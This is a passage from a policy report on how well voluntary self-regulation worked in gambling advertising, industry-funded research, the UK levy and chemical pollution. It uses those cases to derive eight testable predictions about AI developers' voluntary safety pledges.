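Still, a club that removes a gambling sponsor from its shirt front gives up something valuable. Brown cites an estimate by the research company Nielsen that shirt-front deals at clubs outside the six richest are now worth about £9 million a year on average. By contrast, the bookmakers who promised in 2013 to end window advertising gave up nothing, because they had already stopped it.

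Critics predicted that the change would make little difference, because shirt fronts accounted for only 9.7 per cent of live match messages in the 2025 count. Without the crowded lead-ins, the share would have been about 13 per cent. Researchers at the University of Nottingham found a much higher share in YouTube highlights of ten matches from the end of the 2025/26 season. SBC News' *Study shows stark differences in bookies’ presence during Premier League* reports that shirt fronts accounted for 27 per cent of gambling appearances in those highlights and pitchside boards for 50 per cent. The sample is small, but many children watch football through highlights, and the pledge may matter more for them than the Bristol figures suggest.

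The first count under the new rule covered the opening weekend of August 2026. *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the Bristol team found 15,571 gambling messages across all media, 11,205 of them in seven live matches. The total was 43 per cent lower than in 2025 but still 42 per cent higher than in 2023. iGB's *Premier League shirt ban cuts gambling exposure by just 10.5%, study finds* (2026) gives the overall fall as 10.5 per cent, but that is the researchers' estimate of how much the shirt pledge alone reduced messages in live matches. Much of the remaining fall was in sponsorship lead-ins, which the pledge did not cover.

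Branding on sleeves and training kit rose by 362 per cent, but from a small base. Sleeves had produced only about 175 live match messages in 2025, so a rise of that size would add about 630, compared with the roughly 2,100 that had come from shirt fronts. The true base was probably somewhat larger because it included training kit. Pitchside boards made up 72 per cent of live match messages in 2026, a larger share than before, but the number of messages on them seems to have fallen too. On this evidence, the pledge modestly reduced gambling messages, and branding that moved elsewhere on players' clothing replaced part of what was removed. One weekend is not enough to be confident about the size of either effect.

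Sponsors were also still adjusting. Insider Sport (2026) reports that Manchester United signed a record training-kit deal with the bookmaker Betway. Players wear training kit for warm-ups, press conferences and much of the behind-the-scenes video that clubs post online. A count that focuses on live broadcasts will miss a good deal of this exposure.

### Why the branding could move

The whistle-to-whistle ban and the shirt pledge each cover one advertising channel. A company can therefore keep its promise in full and spend the money it saves on another channel. It doesn't need to plan a way around the rule, because clubs and broadcasters have other space to sell and good reason to offer it.

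Promises about particular advertising channels are popular because they are easy to check. If the rule is that shirt fronts carry no bookmakers' logos, nobody has to decide whether a logo there is excessive. The sponsorship code's broader aim of limiting gambling sponsorship's "reach and promotion to children" is much closer to what people care about, but it sets no maximum, so a club could argue that almost any amount of branding complies. The companies and clubs have made exact promises only about small things. An exact promise about something larger, such as a limit on how much of a broadcast may show any gambling brand, would be harder to get round.

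Making a narrow promise into law would not solve the problem, because a rule's scope matters as much as its legal force. Many betting-shop customers responded to the statutory £50 rule by staking just under £50, and a law that banned only television commercials would leave pitchside boards as unrestricted as the voluntary agreement does. In the Nottingham study, gambling brands were visible for 1.5 per cent of the highlights of the 2026 World Cup, compared with 33 per cent in the Premier League. Football's world governing body had more control over the whole advertising environment at the World Cup, and had a single traditional bookmaker as a partner. The Premier League could not simply copy the World Cup, which had no club sponsors to satisfy, but the gap suggests that exposure can be much lower when one organisation controls most of the advertising channels.

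### Whether government has stepped in

By the autumn of 2026, no law had replaced the whistle-to-whistle ban, the sponsorship code or the shirt pledge. The government could intervene without a new Act of Parliament because, as Rossi and colleagues point out, the Gambling Act 2005 already lets ministers regulate gambling advertising. In 2023 the Gambling Commission recommended limits on the amount and frequency of gambling adverts at elite sports venues, according to the BBC. Two years later the government was still saying that it would consult the evidence and work with industry "to further raise standards".

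Gallagher reports that the department responsible for gambling responded similarly to the 2026 count, welcoming the shirt pledge as a complement to existing codes. By contrast, Italy, Spain, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium have restricted gambling marketing by regulation. The Netherlands gave clubs time to find new sponsors, which answers the most practical objection to a ban.

Pressure for legislation has grown. In September 2026 a House of Lords committee following up the 2020 inquiry into gambling harm recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, with a transition period and some exemptions. It called the present, partly self-regulatory system insufficient and said that governments had been "far too passive" about digital advertising. The committee acknowledged that a ban would shrink the industry, which may help explain why ministers have preferred agreements that the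 industry will accept.

The government has gone furthest on sponsors without a British licence. In the 2025 count, eleven such brands accounted for 8.6 per cent of live match messages. Rossi and colleagues treat this as a breach of football's sponsorship code, but the clause they quote calls for licensed companies only where a deal gives people in Britain a way to gamble. Many of these sponsors target viewers in Asia and offer no service in Britain, so the code allows their deals as long as clubs obey the general law on advertising unlawful gambling.

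Ministers have promised to ban unlicensed sponsors, but the ban was not in force when the 2026/27 season began. In September, *11 of 20 Premier League Clubs Now Carry an Unlicensed Gambling Sponsor* (Tupikova, 2026) took its figure from Entain, a licensed gambling company that competes with unlicensed firms for customers and sponsorship. Entain's chief executive, Stella David, wanted the law brought in immediately, "even if that means clubs ordering new kit mid-season".

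## Britain's voluntary payments for research and treatment

To hold a licence, British gambling companies had to contribute money to research, prevention and treatment, but they could choose how much to give. Some of this money funded studies of the industry's own codes, including NatCen's evaluation of the bookmakers' code. In April 2025 the government replaced this arrangement with a compulsory levy.

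### A duty to pay with no set amount

The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy on gambling companies, but for almost twenty years no government used it. Instead, the Gambling Commission made a yearly contribution a condition of companies' licences. DCMS's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* explains that the Commission had no legal power to set an amount, so contributions varied widely. A token payment was enough to comply, so a compliance check would have shown the regulator almost nothing about how much a company gave.

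Most of the money went to one charity, GambleAware. It began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust, became the Responsible Gambling Trust in 2012, and took its current name in 2016 (GambleAware, 2026). In 2018 it said it needed at least £10 million a year (GambleAware, 2018), and in 2019/20 it received almost exactly that amount.

Donations then grew quickly. In July 2019, after meetings with the minister responsible for gambling, five of the largest companies (four after mergers) promised to raise their contributions over four years from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent of gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win back. In 2020 the companies said that £100 million of these contributions would go to GambleAware for treatment.

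| Year | Donations to GambleAware |
|---|---|
| 2019/20 | £10.05 million |
| 2020/21 | £19 million |
| 2021/22 | £34.7 million |
| 2022/23 | £46.5 million |
| 2023/24 | £49.5 million |
| 2024/25 | £24.3 million |

The large companies seem to have kept their £100 million promise, at least in total. Flutter and Entain, two of the four, gave £13.6 million between them in 2020/21 (SBC News, *Big Four RET commitment sees GambleAware donations top £19m*, 2021). The four together gave £42.9 million in 2022/23 (SBC News, *GambleAware*, 2023) and £46.6 million the following year (SBC News, *GambleAware receives £49.5m in voluntary donations in 2023/24*, 2024). These donations alone total about £103 million.

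It is harder to tell whether each company reached 1 per cent. In 2022/23 Flutter gave £16.4 million and bet365 gave £4.9 million, but donation figures alone do not show what share of its revenue each company gave. The regulator published the total for each charity but not what each company paid.

The companies offered more when a levy looked more likely. DCMS had considered the case for one in 2018, the year before the large companies made their promise. During the government's later review of the whole Gambling Act, the Betting and Gaming Council offered to extend the 1 per cent rate to all its online members, with 0.4 per cent from casinos. The companies may also have wanted to pay for better treatment. But the power to impose a levy had existed since 2005, and they made their largest offers when ministers were considering using it.

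The four-year commitment ended in March 2024, and donations to GambleAware halved. Some of the money went to other charities, which received about £5 million more than they had two years earlier. But total contributions to charities fell from over £53 million in 2022/23 to £36.4 million in 2024/25, according to the Gambling Commission's quarterly figures. The government had asked companies to keep paying at existing levels until the levy began. Companies that cut their payments did not break their licence condition, because it had never set an amount.

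The industry could have afforded more. *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026* (Dawson, 2026) reports that gross gambling yield rose by 4.4 per cent in the year to March 2026, so the previous year's yield was about £16.7 billion. The £36.4 million that companies contributed that previous year was about 22p for every £100 they won from customers.

### What a company saves by paying little

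Some donations were tiny. In a list of gifts to GambleAware for April to June 2024, SBC News (2024) found £7 from GameBeat Studio and £10 from the bookmaker Angus Wallace. The largest gift that quarter was £40,000. These quarterly figures are limited evidence of underpayment, because companies usually gave most of their money later in the year and a very small business might owe only a few pounds at any reasonable rate. The yearly totals are better evidence. In 2023/24 the four largest companies gave 94 per cent of the money, and all the other donors together gave £2.9 million.

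An invented example shows why a company might withhold payment. Ten online companies each win £500 million a year from customers. If each pays 1 per cent, or £5 million, the fund receives £50 million. Suppose every pound in the fund is worth £3 to the industry, because treatment improves the industry's reputation and makes harsh new rules less likely, and the companies share this benefit equally. Each company then gets £15 million of benefit for its £5 million, a net gain of £10 million.

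Now suppose one company cuts its payment to 0.01 per cent, or £50,000, and saves £4.95 million. The smaller fund costs the industry £14.85 million in lost benefit, but the company bears only a tenth of that, about £1.5 million, so it ends up almost £3.5 million better off. Its nine rivals each lose about £1.5 million, although their own payments haven't changed. If all ten companies make the same cut, the fund shrinks to £500,000 and each company's net gain falls from £10 million to £100,000.

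The same arithmetic may explain why the biggest companies paid most. With these numbers, a company that received more than a third of the benefit would gain by paying even if nobody else did. Four companies that promise together can reach that share even if none of them would alone. Ministers also invite the large bookmakers to meetings, while a small online casino can reasonably expect nobody to notice what it gives.

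### Who controlled the research

The Responsible Gambling Trust commissioned research on the companies that funded it, and people from those companies helped run the trust. In May 2012, industry insiders dominated its board, according to Civil Society's *Responsible Gambling Trust restructures board* (2012). InterGame listed the chief executives of Ladbrokes and of the online gambling companies' trade association among the trustees. The chairman, Neil Goulden, had been chief executive of the bookmaker Gala Coral. By November 2012, half the trustees were independent of the industry, and by 2018 all of them were.

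In an article on PoliticsHome, campaigners accused the trust of repeatedly hiring the same academics and setting them questions too narrow to hurt the industry. They wanted a separate body to commission the research and a licence condition requiring companies to give researchers access. In February 2016 The Times reported that more than half of the trust's trustees and senior executives had worked for bookmakers.

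The Responsible Gambling Trust (2016) called the article "riddled with errors". It said only three of its eleven trustees had any link to bookmaking and none of its four senior executives had worked for a bookmaker, though two had worked in casinos. This answered the claim about bookmakers but not the wider concern about the gambling industry. The board gained a majority of fully independent trustees only that June, when a former health service executive replaced Goulden (SBC News, 2016).

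The trust's procedures gave it a better defence. Trustees with industry links took no part in overseeing research, outside academics reviewed every study, and the trust published them all. The trust also argued that good relations with companies gave researchers access to data, venues and customers they could not otherwise reach. GREO's *Systems of funding for gambling research*, a review of how different countries pay for this research, accepts that this is an advantage where no rule requires companies to give researchers access.

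The Times also objected that the trust had hired Featurespace, an analytics company with business in the gambling industry, to study fixed-odds betting terminals. The trust replied that the work needed someone who understood gambling data and that Featurespace had led only one of the seven reports. It did not address the newspaper's question about why Featurespace had said publicly that a £2 maximum stake would be ineffective, when its research had not tested one.

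There is little direct evidence on whether the money changed what researchers found. GREO's review found only a few published studies of the question in gambling, far fewer than in tobacco or alcohol. The best known, *Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013), drew on interviews with 109 people. According to The Independent's *Is gambling research biased?*, it concluded that dependence on industry money had blocked critical research, and that a "cosy club mentality" joined companies, government and researchers. The interviews are good evidence that people in the field believed this, but they can't show how often a funder changed a result.

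The NatCen evaluation's findings did not favour the bookmakers, which suggests that funders' influence over findings may not have been the main problem, though Webb's account of the evaluation's delayed release raises doubts about timing. Funders can also affect research by choosing its questions. Even an honest study of whether computers can spot problem gamblers would not show what would happen if the maximum stake fell to £2.

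The later charity has a stronger claim to independence. GambleAware (2026) says that it took no instructions from donors, and that in 2024 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, considered a complaint and found no evidence of industry influence. GambleAware also campaigned for the levy that led to its closure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it served its donors. But the Commission's finding concerned a charity whose board had been fully independent for years, so it is weak evidence about the earlier charity, which commissioned the terminal research.

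Suspicion of the industry's voluntary payments could keep them from being used, even if it was unfair. NHS England, which ran the health service in England, had been receiving £1.2 million a year from GambleAware for specialist clinics. From April 2022 it refused the money because of concerns about voluntary funding from the industry.

### Why the government chose a levy

The government announced the levy in a white paper in April 2023, and a new government confirmed it the following year. DCMS's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gives two main reasons for the levy: many companies "do not pay their fair share", and the industry was perceived to have too much influence over how charities spent the money. The department argued that this distrust damaged research and made it harder to join up treatment services. It did not say the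 perception was correct, and had itself defended GambleAware's independence.

The Betting and Gaming Council said its members made up 90 per cent of the industry, so its offer might have dealt with much of the first complaint. But the larger sum would still have been a donation, so companies could have withdrawn it when their pledge ended, and the health service might have gone on refusing it.

The industry's offer may still have influenced the levy. In October 2023, the government first proposed rates of 1 per cent for online companies and 0.4 per cent for casinos and betting shops. The council had offered the same rates for online companies and casinos. The government wanted to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, and it increased the rates after the regulator calculated that they would bring in only about £84 million. The final rates are higher for online gambling because the government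 considered each sector's links to harm and its fixed costs.

| Type of business | Levy rate | Yearly cost on £10 million of yield |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% | £110,000 |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% | £50,000 |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres, racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% | £20,000 |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, machine makers and repairers | 0.1% | £10,000 |

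Charity lotteries pay 0.1 per cent on a different measure of income. The National Lottery is exempt, as is any business that would owe less than £10. The online company in the example above would owe £5.5 million whether or not its rivals paid, so it could no longer save money by waiting for them.

Companies also no longer have any say over who receives the money. The Gambling Commission collects it, and according to DCMS's *Statutory gambling levy*, half goes to NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments for treatment. Another 30 per cent goes to prevention, which in England is led by the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, part of the health department. The remaining 20 per cent goes to research, and most of that is distributed by UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body.

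### The levy's first year

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, as Murray (2025) told parliament. That was more than three times what companies gave in the last voluntary year, and well above the government's forecast.

Companies had to pay the levy by 1 October 2025, but charities in England could not draw on the new prevention grants until April 2026, just after GambleAware closed. In March 2026 the government hurriedly set up a fund for charities that had relied on the old system and failed to win money from the new one. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reports that the fund offered three months of support because the tight timetable for awarding the new money had created a risk of a funding gap.

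Charities complained about the decisions too. Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout* describes objections that the scoring of bids favoured single regional providers over smaller organisations, and that NHS England had not been open about its funding choices. NHS England, which had received the largest share of the money, was also facing abolition (SBC News, 2026), so it would not be able to complete the programme. The charities had an obvious interest in the outcome, but people who lose a counsellor when a local service closes may not find another quickly.

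By the autumn, OHID had set aside £12 million of the money for English councils in 2026/27 and the same amount for 2027/28 (SBC News, *OHID commits £12m funding for local councils to reduce gambling harms*, 2026). Its prevention fund included 40 charities and groups by November (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026).

None of this yet shows that the levy has reduced harm. The treatment network that GambleAware funded saw 11,960 people in 2024/25, which provides a baseline for the new system, but treating more people wouldn't show that fewer need treatment. The government plans a formal review by 2030. Researchers who want to test the industry's promises before then no longer need its money, but they may still need its permission to see the data, because the levy requires companies to pay but not to share data.

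## What the gambling cases have in common and what they predict

Britain's levy turned a voluntary payment into a legal duty. Governments also overrode the bookmakers' code on gambling machines and Victoria's codes as they applied to the casino. They left most of Queensland's code and the football agreements alone.

| Promise | Who wrote it | Who checked | What companies kept | What changed | What replaced it |
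|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland's code | Industry, community groups and government | Academics, inspectors with checklists, then the state auditor | 40 to 60 per cent of practices in most venues studied | Unknown, for lack of baseline data | Laws on exclusion and training, but no mandatory code for clubs and hotels |
| Victoria's codes, including Crown's | Each company, under state requirements | The regulator, academics, then a royal commission | Signs and leaflets, but rarely the promise to approach gamblers | No measured benefit from the codes | Compulsory cards and loss limits, at the casino only |
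| Bookmakers' machine code | Trade association | Researchers working for an industry-funded charity | Alerts, optional limits and age tests | No detectable effect in the first month | The £50 rule in 2015 and a £2 maximum stake in 2019 |
| Football advertising | An industry group, and the clubs for shirt fronts | The trade body and the University of Bristol | Nearly everything, as far as anyone can tell | Fewer commercials and shirt logos, with much other branding left | Nothing by autumn 2026 |
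| Payments for research and treatment | The regulator required a payment and companies chose the amount | The regulator and the main charity published totals | The duty to pay something, and apparently the large companies' £100 million pledge | Donations rose almost fivefold, then halved | A compulsory levy in April 2025 |

Companies broke fewer of these promises than their critics tend to suggest. Crown and many Queensland venues broke theirs, but in the other three cases companies mostly kept their promises, and the main weakness was in the promises themselves. Judging AI developers only by whether they keep their commitments could miss the same problem.

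### Eight predictions

If the conditions that gambling shares with AI produced these results, AI developers' promises should show similar patterns.

1. Companies make promises, and strengthen them, when government seems likely to legislate. British bookmakers accepted limits on their machines in 2003, while ministers were planning a new gambling law. The largest gambling companies promised a tenfold rise in their payments the year after a government department considered a levy. Payments halved once a levy was certain, perhaps because donations could no longer prevent it. It would count against this prediction if AI developers tightened their commitments while governments were losing interest in regulation, or held to costly ones after the threat had gone.

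2. Companies keep promises to display or publish something, and tend to break promises to step in when that would cost them revenue. Victorian pubs had their leaflets out, but in 34 hours researchers never saw staff suggest that anyone take a break. Bookmakers seem to have done better at turning away teenagers, who brought in little money. The football clubs are an awkward case for this prediction, because they gave up valuable shirt sponsorship, though only after three years' notice. A developer that repeatedly delayed or withdrew a profitable model because its own policy required it, with no law behind the policy, would count against the prediction.

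3. Companies word their promises so that they catch little of what they already do. Some promises are vague, like Crown's about "long periods", and others are exact but small, like the ban on television commercials. Bookmakers set their alerts at levels that fewer than a tenth of sessions reached. One way to test this is to apply a promise to the company's conduct on the day it signed. If developers' promises would often have forced them to stop or delay something they were then doing, the prediction is wrong.

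4. Either the industry pays for the checks or the checks test paperwork. Queensland's inspectors filled in checklists that said little about how venues treated people at risk. An industry-funded charity published the evaluation of the bookmakers' code, and the bookmakers' association saw it first. The Bristol researchers needed nobody's permission, because football is on television. The prediction would fail if developers routinely opened their internal records to evaluators whom they had neither chosen nor paid, and who were free to publish.

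5. When everyone shares the benefit of a promise but each company bears its own cost, some companies leave the cost to others. Four companies gave 94 per cent of the donations to Britain's main gambling charity in 2023/24. Among AI developers, it would count against this prediction if the less prominent ones spent about as much on safety as the leaders, relative to their size, without a law requiring it.

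6. Laws that cut into revenue come late, usually after an outside inquiry or a scandal. Governments may legislate sooner in ways that suit the industry. The bookmakers' terminals gained secure legal status within two years of the 2003 code, but the £2 stake took more than fifteen years. Crown's compulsory limits came fourteen years after its first code and followed a royal commission. The levy needed no scandal, though it took almost twenty years. A law that seriously restricted AI developers within about five years of their first pledges, with no inquiry or disaster to prompt it, would be evidence against the prediction.

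7. Legal backing achieves little where nobody inspects the conduct itself. Crown's code was a condition of its licence, and the regulator reviewed the casino without comparing the code with a day's records. Legal force does have some value on its own, since managers in Queensland understood the legally required parts of their code best. The prediction would be wrong if developers turned out to obey legal duties that nobody verified about as well as those that inspectors tested.

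8. Companies keep a promise more often when outsiders can mark it pass or fail. A bookmaker either serves the young-looking tester or asks for identification. Bookmakers also launched their national self-exclusion scheme in the month the regulator had set. Companies may offer such exact promises only on small matters, so this prediction is compatible with the third. It would fail if developers missed fixed dates and published thresholds as often as they fell short of vague undertakings.

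The fifth prediction is based on a single gambling case, and the sixth has too few examples to establish a timetable. The second has the most evidence, because observers in several places saw the same difference between signs and intervention.

### A test on chemical companies

These patterns might be peculiar to gambling. The American chemical industry offers a stronger test, because US law requires its plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that didn't.

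The industry's main trade association launched the programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s. Nash studied environmental codes across American industries and found that trade associations adopted them where the public and government thought an industry lacked self-control or was unsafe.

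Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices, but they set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement with a programme to use less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

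Economists had two reasons to expect such a programme to fail, adverse selection and moral hazard. If an association cannot keep bad performers out, they have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Once membership protects a company, it can also make less effort. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free-riding, the problem behind the fifth prediction. Other scholars thought that members could do without penalties, because executives might shame laggards at meetings, companies might come to accept new standards as normal, and good methods might spread.

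King and Lenox tested these ideas on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller accidental release required emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the estimated norm for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

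Members were dirtier than comparable non-members, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The second finding is less secure, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. But that estimate depends mostly on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The safest conclusion is that there was no sign that membership sped up improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

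The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before, so the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. A trade association that published only the total, without the comparison group, could have credited the programme with the acceleration. The gambling industry's figure of a 97 per cent fall in the adverts children saw has a similar weakness.

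King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had by one scholar's account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Fewer companies took part than in chemicals, and they competed less. The institute had twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent enough to be unbiased and have enough access to know what is happening. That supports the fourth and seventh predictions, though the nuclear industry is only one example and differed from chemicals in other ways.

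Responsible Care later changed. In 2002 an industry representative, responding to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, said that a modernised system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He has an interest in that account, but the case is a reasonable example of a weak code improving after outsiders measured it.

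### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which fits the seventh prediction. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked least well at the facilities that most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

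They also found that facilities more often kept commitments made without an explicit threat of penalties. This complicates the first prediction. A threat may get a company to make a promise, but a company that signs only to remove the threat has little reason to do more afterwards. Close inspection seems to help in a way that pressure at signing does not. However, regulators were already enforcing a law at these facilities, so the finding may not apply to industries with hardly any inspectors.

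### Did binding limits do better in Norway?

Most gambling codes rely on customers choosing a limit or staff choosing to intervene, but Norway removed both choices. In 2001, more than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norwegian shops, bus stations and other public places. The government banned the machines from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed them at the end of June 2007. State-owned Norsk Tipping replaced them with about a fifth as many machines, mainly from 2009. Players had to use a personal card, which blocked further play once they reached a maximum loss.

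*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) reports surveys of 2,000 people a year. On average, 18.7 per cent had played the machines in the past year in 2005–2007, compared with 1.5 per cent in 2008–2013. Total gambling revenue fell by about a third, from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Calls to the national helpline fell from 2,100 to 657 over the same years. Engebø worked for the Norwegian regulator, but the changes are large, and the fall in machine play is hard to dispute.

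The effect on problem gambling is less certain. Engebø and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people at moderate risk or worse fell from 5.5 per cent in 2005 to 3.6 per cent in 2008. It rose to 4.4 per cent in 2010, after the new machines arrived, fell to 3.0 per cent in 2013, and rose again to 4.5 per cent in 2019. The surveys did not all use the same methods. SINTEF, a research institute, ran its own surveys before and after the ban. Its *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban* reports no significant change in the prevalence of gambling among people with a gambling problem. In SINTEF's follow-up interviews, about half of the former machine players had cut down a lot or stopped, while the rest gambled as much as before or more.

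Rossow (2014), in *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway*, examined each step separately. The banknote ban reduced spending on the machines and problem gambling among young people, but not among adults. Removing the machines reduced problem gambling among adults, but the results for young people were mixed. When the new machines arrived, spending, helpline calls and adult gambling problems all rose, though not to their earlier levels. Rossow warned that falling response rates and small numbers of problem gamblers made the surveys unreliable. In a 2016 review, Rossow and a co-author still concluded that, overall, studies suggested the restrictions had reduced spending and problem gambling.

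Some of the money moved to other gambling. The machines brought in roughly 5.3 billion kroner in 2005, about 45 per cent of all revenue, but total revenue fell by only 3.8 billion. Other registered gambling must therefore have grown by about 1.5 billion, which is about 28 per cent of what the machines had taken. Part of that growth would probably have happened anyway, but the figures may miss money that went to foreign websites. The share of people using those sites rose only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent, and the share visiting bingo halls, which still had similar machines, from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

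*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 former machine players and found no sign that they switched to other games. Both rounds of questions took place in 2007, so the study could not detect later switching. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems*, however, reported that sports betting, online games and lotteries quickly took the machines' place.

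*After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013), a study of 99 patients at a Bergen clinic, seems to support this. Patients who came after the ban mostly gambled online or on sports, and they had more severe problems, including more suicide attempts. But these differences don't show that the ban made anyone's problems worse. If the ban helped some machine players enough that they no longer needed treatment, people with other gambling problems would make up a larger share of the clinic's patients even if their number stayed the same.

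The effect of Norway's loss limits cannot be isolated, because they were introduced together with a cut in the number of machines and a state monopoly. The effect of limits is easier to isolate in Finland. Before 2021, customers of Finland's state monopoly could choose whether to identify themselves at a gambling machine, and only 10 per cent of machine play was identified. Identification then became compulsory in stages, and maximum losses of €500 a day and €2,000 a month followed in September 2021.

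In *The implementation of mandatory identification in land-based electronic gambling machines*, Selin, Marionneau and colleagues (2025) examined the accounts of 28,351 machine players. They found that the loss limits were associated with a fall of about €25 in a player's average monthly losses. Once identification became compulsory, recorded losses doubled among people who had already been identifying themselves voluntarily. These people had apparently done about half their gambling anonymously, which suggests that even willing users of a voluntary tool go without it much of the time.

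Finland was also removing machines and lifting pandemic restrictions that year, so the €25 associated with the limits may not be their true effect. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* found that online gambling with the monopoly did not fully replace the lost machine play, though its data did not include spending on foreign sites.

A binding government rule can also fail to achieve its aim. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which gambling revenue rose after South Australia cut the number of machines allowed in venues. According to *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines*, larger cuts produce better results, and total removal produces the sharpest falls. Livingstone, Rintoul and Francis (2014), in *What is the evidence for harm minimisation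 measures in gambling venues?*, found limited evidence for most of the measures in Australian venues' codes. Steps outside the venues' control, such as removing cash machines and lowering maximum bets, seemed to have larger effects. Livingstone and Rintoul have both criticised industry codes elsewhere, but their review found modest support for self-exclusion.

Norsk Tipping has also offered online casino games since 2014, with compulsory loss limits, to draw players away from foreign sites. The Norwegian regulator Lotteritilsynet's report *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) records that first-time calls to the helpline about gambling rose by 44 per cent in 2025, to 562. Online casinos were the main or only problem in 422 of them. Of those 422 calls, 65 per cent concerned only foreign operators and 4 per cent concerned only Norsk Tipping, even though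 the company estimates that it had 65 per cent of the casino market. This difference is encouraging for the limits, although another 110 calls involved both. The regulator still worries about the company's casino games, which had 400,000 players in 2025, about twice as many as five years earlier.

The limits also need testing. A technical fault let 806 customers of Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horse races, gamble past their loss limits at various times between December 2022 and September 2025. Lotteritilsynet fined the company 6 million kroner. It fined Norsk Tipping 36 million kroner because, for four months in 2024, people using its app on Apple devices could not exclude themselves from gambling. In these and other cases it found that the companies had not tested their systems properly. Norsk Rikstoto also lets customers add the past year's winnings to their loss limits, and 97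 per cent of its high-risk customers have turned this on.

Voluntary tools can improve under the same kind of scrutiny. After the regulator complained that Norsk Tipping's self-exclusion function was not good enough, the company made it easier to find, and exclusions from all its games rose by 200 per cent. Customers still chose whether to use the tool. A private company might have resisted longer than Norsk Tipping, which the state owns.

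### Weaknesses in the evidence

Researchers and journalists have more reason to study a code that seems to be failing, and casinos that treat their customers well don't prompt public inquiries. Some codes may therefore have succeeded and left little record. This bias is smaller in Queensland, where academics began visiting venues within months of the code's launch, and in the bookmakers' case, where the industry commissioned the evaluation.

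The bias most weakens claims about how often codes fail, so none of the eight predictions gives a rate. It matters less for comparisons within one code. On the same visits to Victorian pubs, researchers saw that the signs were on the wall but staff didn't approach gamblers, and a code's reputation can't easily explain that difference.

Few of these studies had a comparison group. The evaluation of the bookmakers' code had one for only a month. Engebø and colleagues had no control country, and gambling was also becoming less common in Sweden and Denmark, though it rose in Finland and Iceland. According to the Nordic Welfare Centre, Rossow found only four examples of research on what happens when governments restrict gambling. Livingstone and colleagues add that researchers may fail to confirm an effect that does exist. King and Lenox could compare members with more than a thousand non-member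 companies, so their study is the best evidence here on what a voluntary code adds, but it concerns pollution rather than gambling.

Hindsight is a problem too. As of December 2026, AI developers have been making public safety pledges for more than three years, and anyone who writes predictions now already knows how some of those pledges turned out. It would be easy to pick only the patterns from gambling that fit, so a match should count for much less than if the predictions dated from 2022. The Queensland studies, the evaluation of the bookmakers' code and King and Lenox's work all appeared years before the first of these pledges, which gives some protection against this problem.

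Some of the predictions are also easier to disprove than others. Governments have been discussing AI rules almost continuously since 2023, so nearly any new promise will seem to follow a threat. That timing is weak evidence for the first prediction unless promises also weaken when the threat recedes. The second and eighth are easier to disprove because a single developer's policy can contain both cheap and costly promises, or both vague and exact ones. The developer's record could show that it kept the costly promises as well as the cheap ones, or the vague ones as well as the exact ones.

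## The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight safety promises at the White House. In May 2024 sixteen companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. Both sets are voluntary codes, with no penalties and no inspector. They differ from most of the gambling codes in that governments brokered and announced them.

### What the companies promised in Washington

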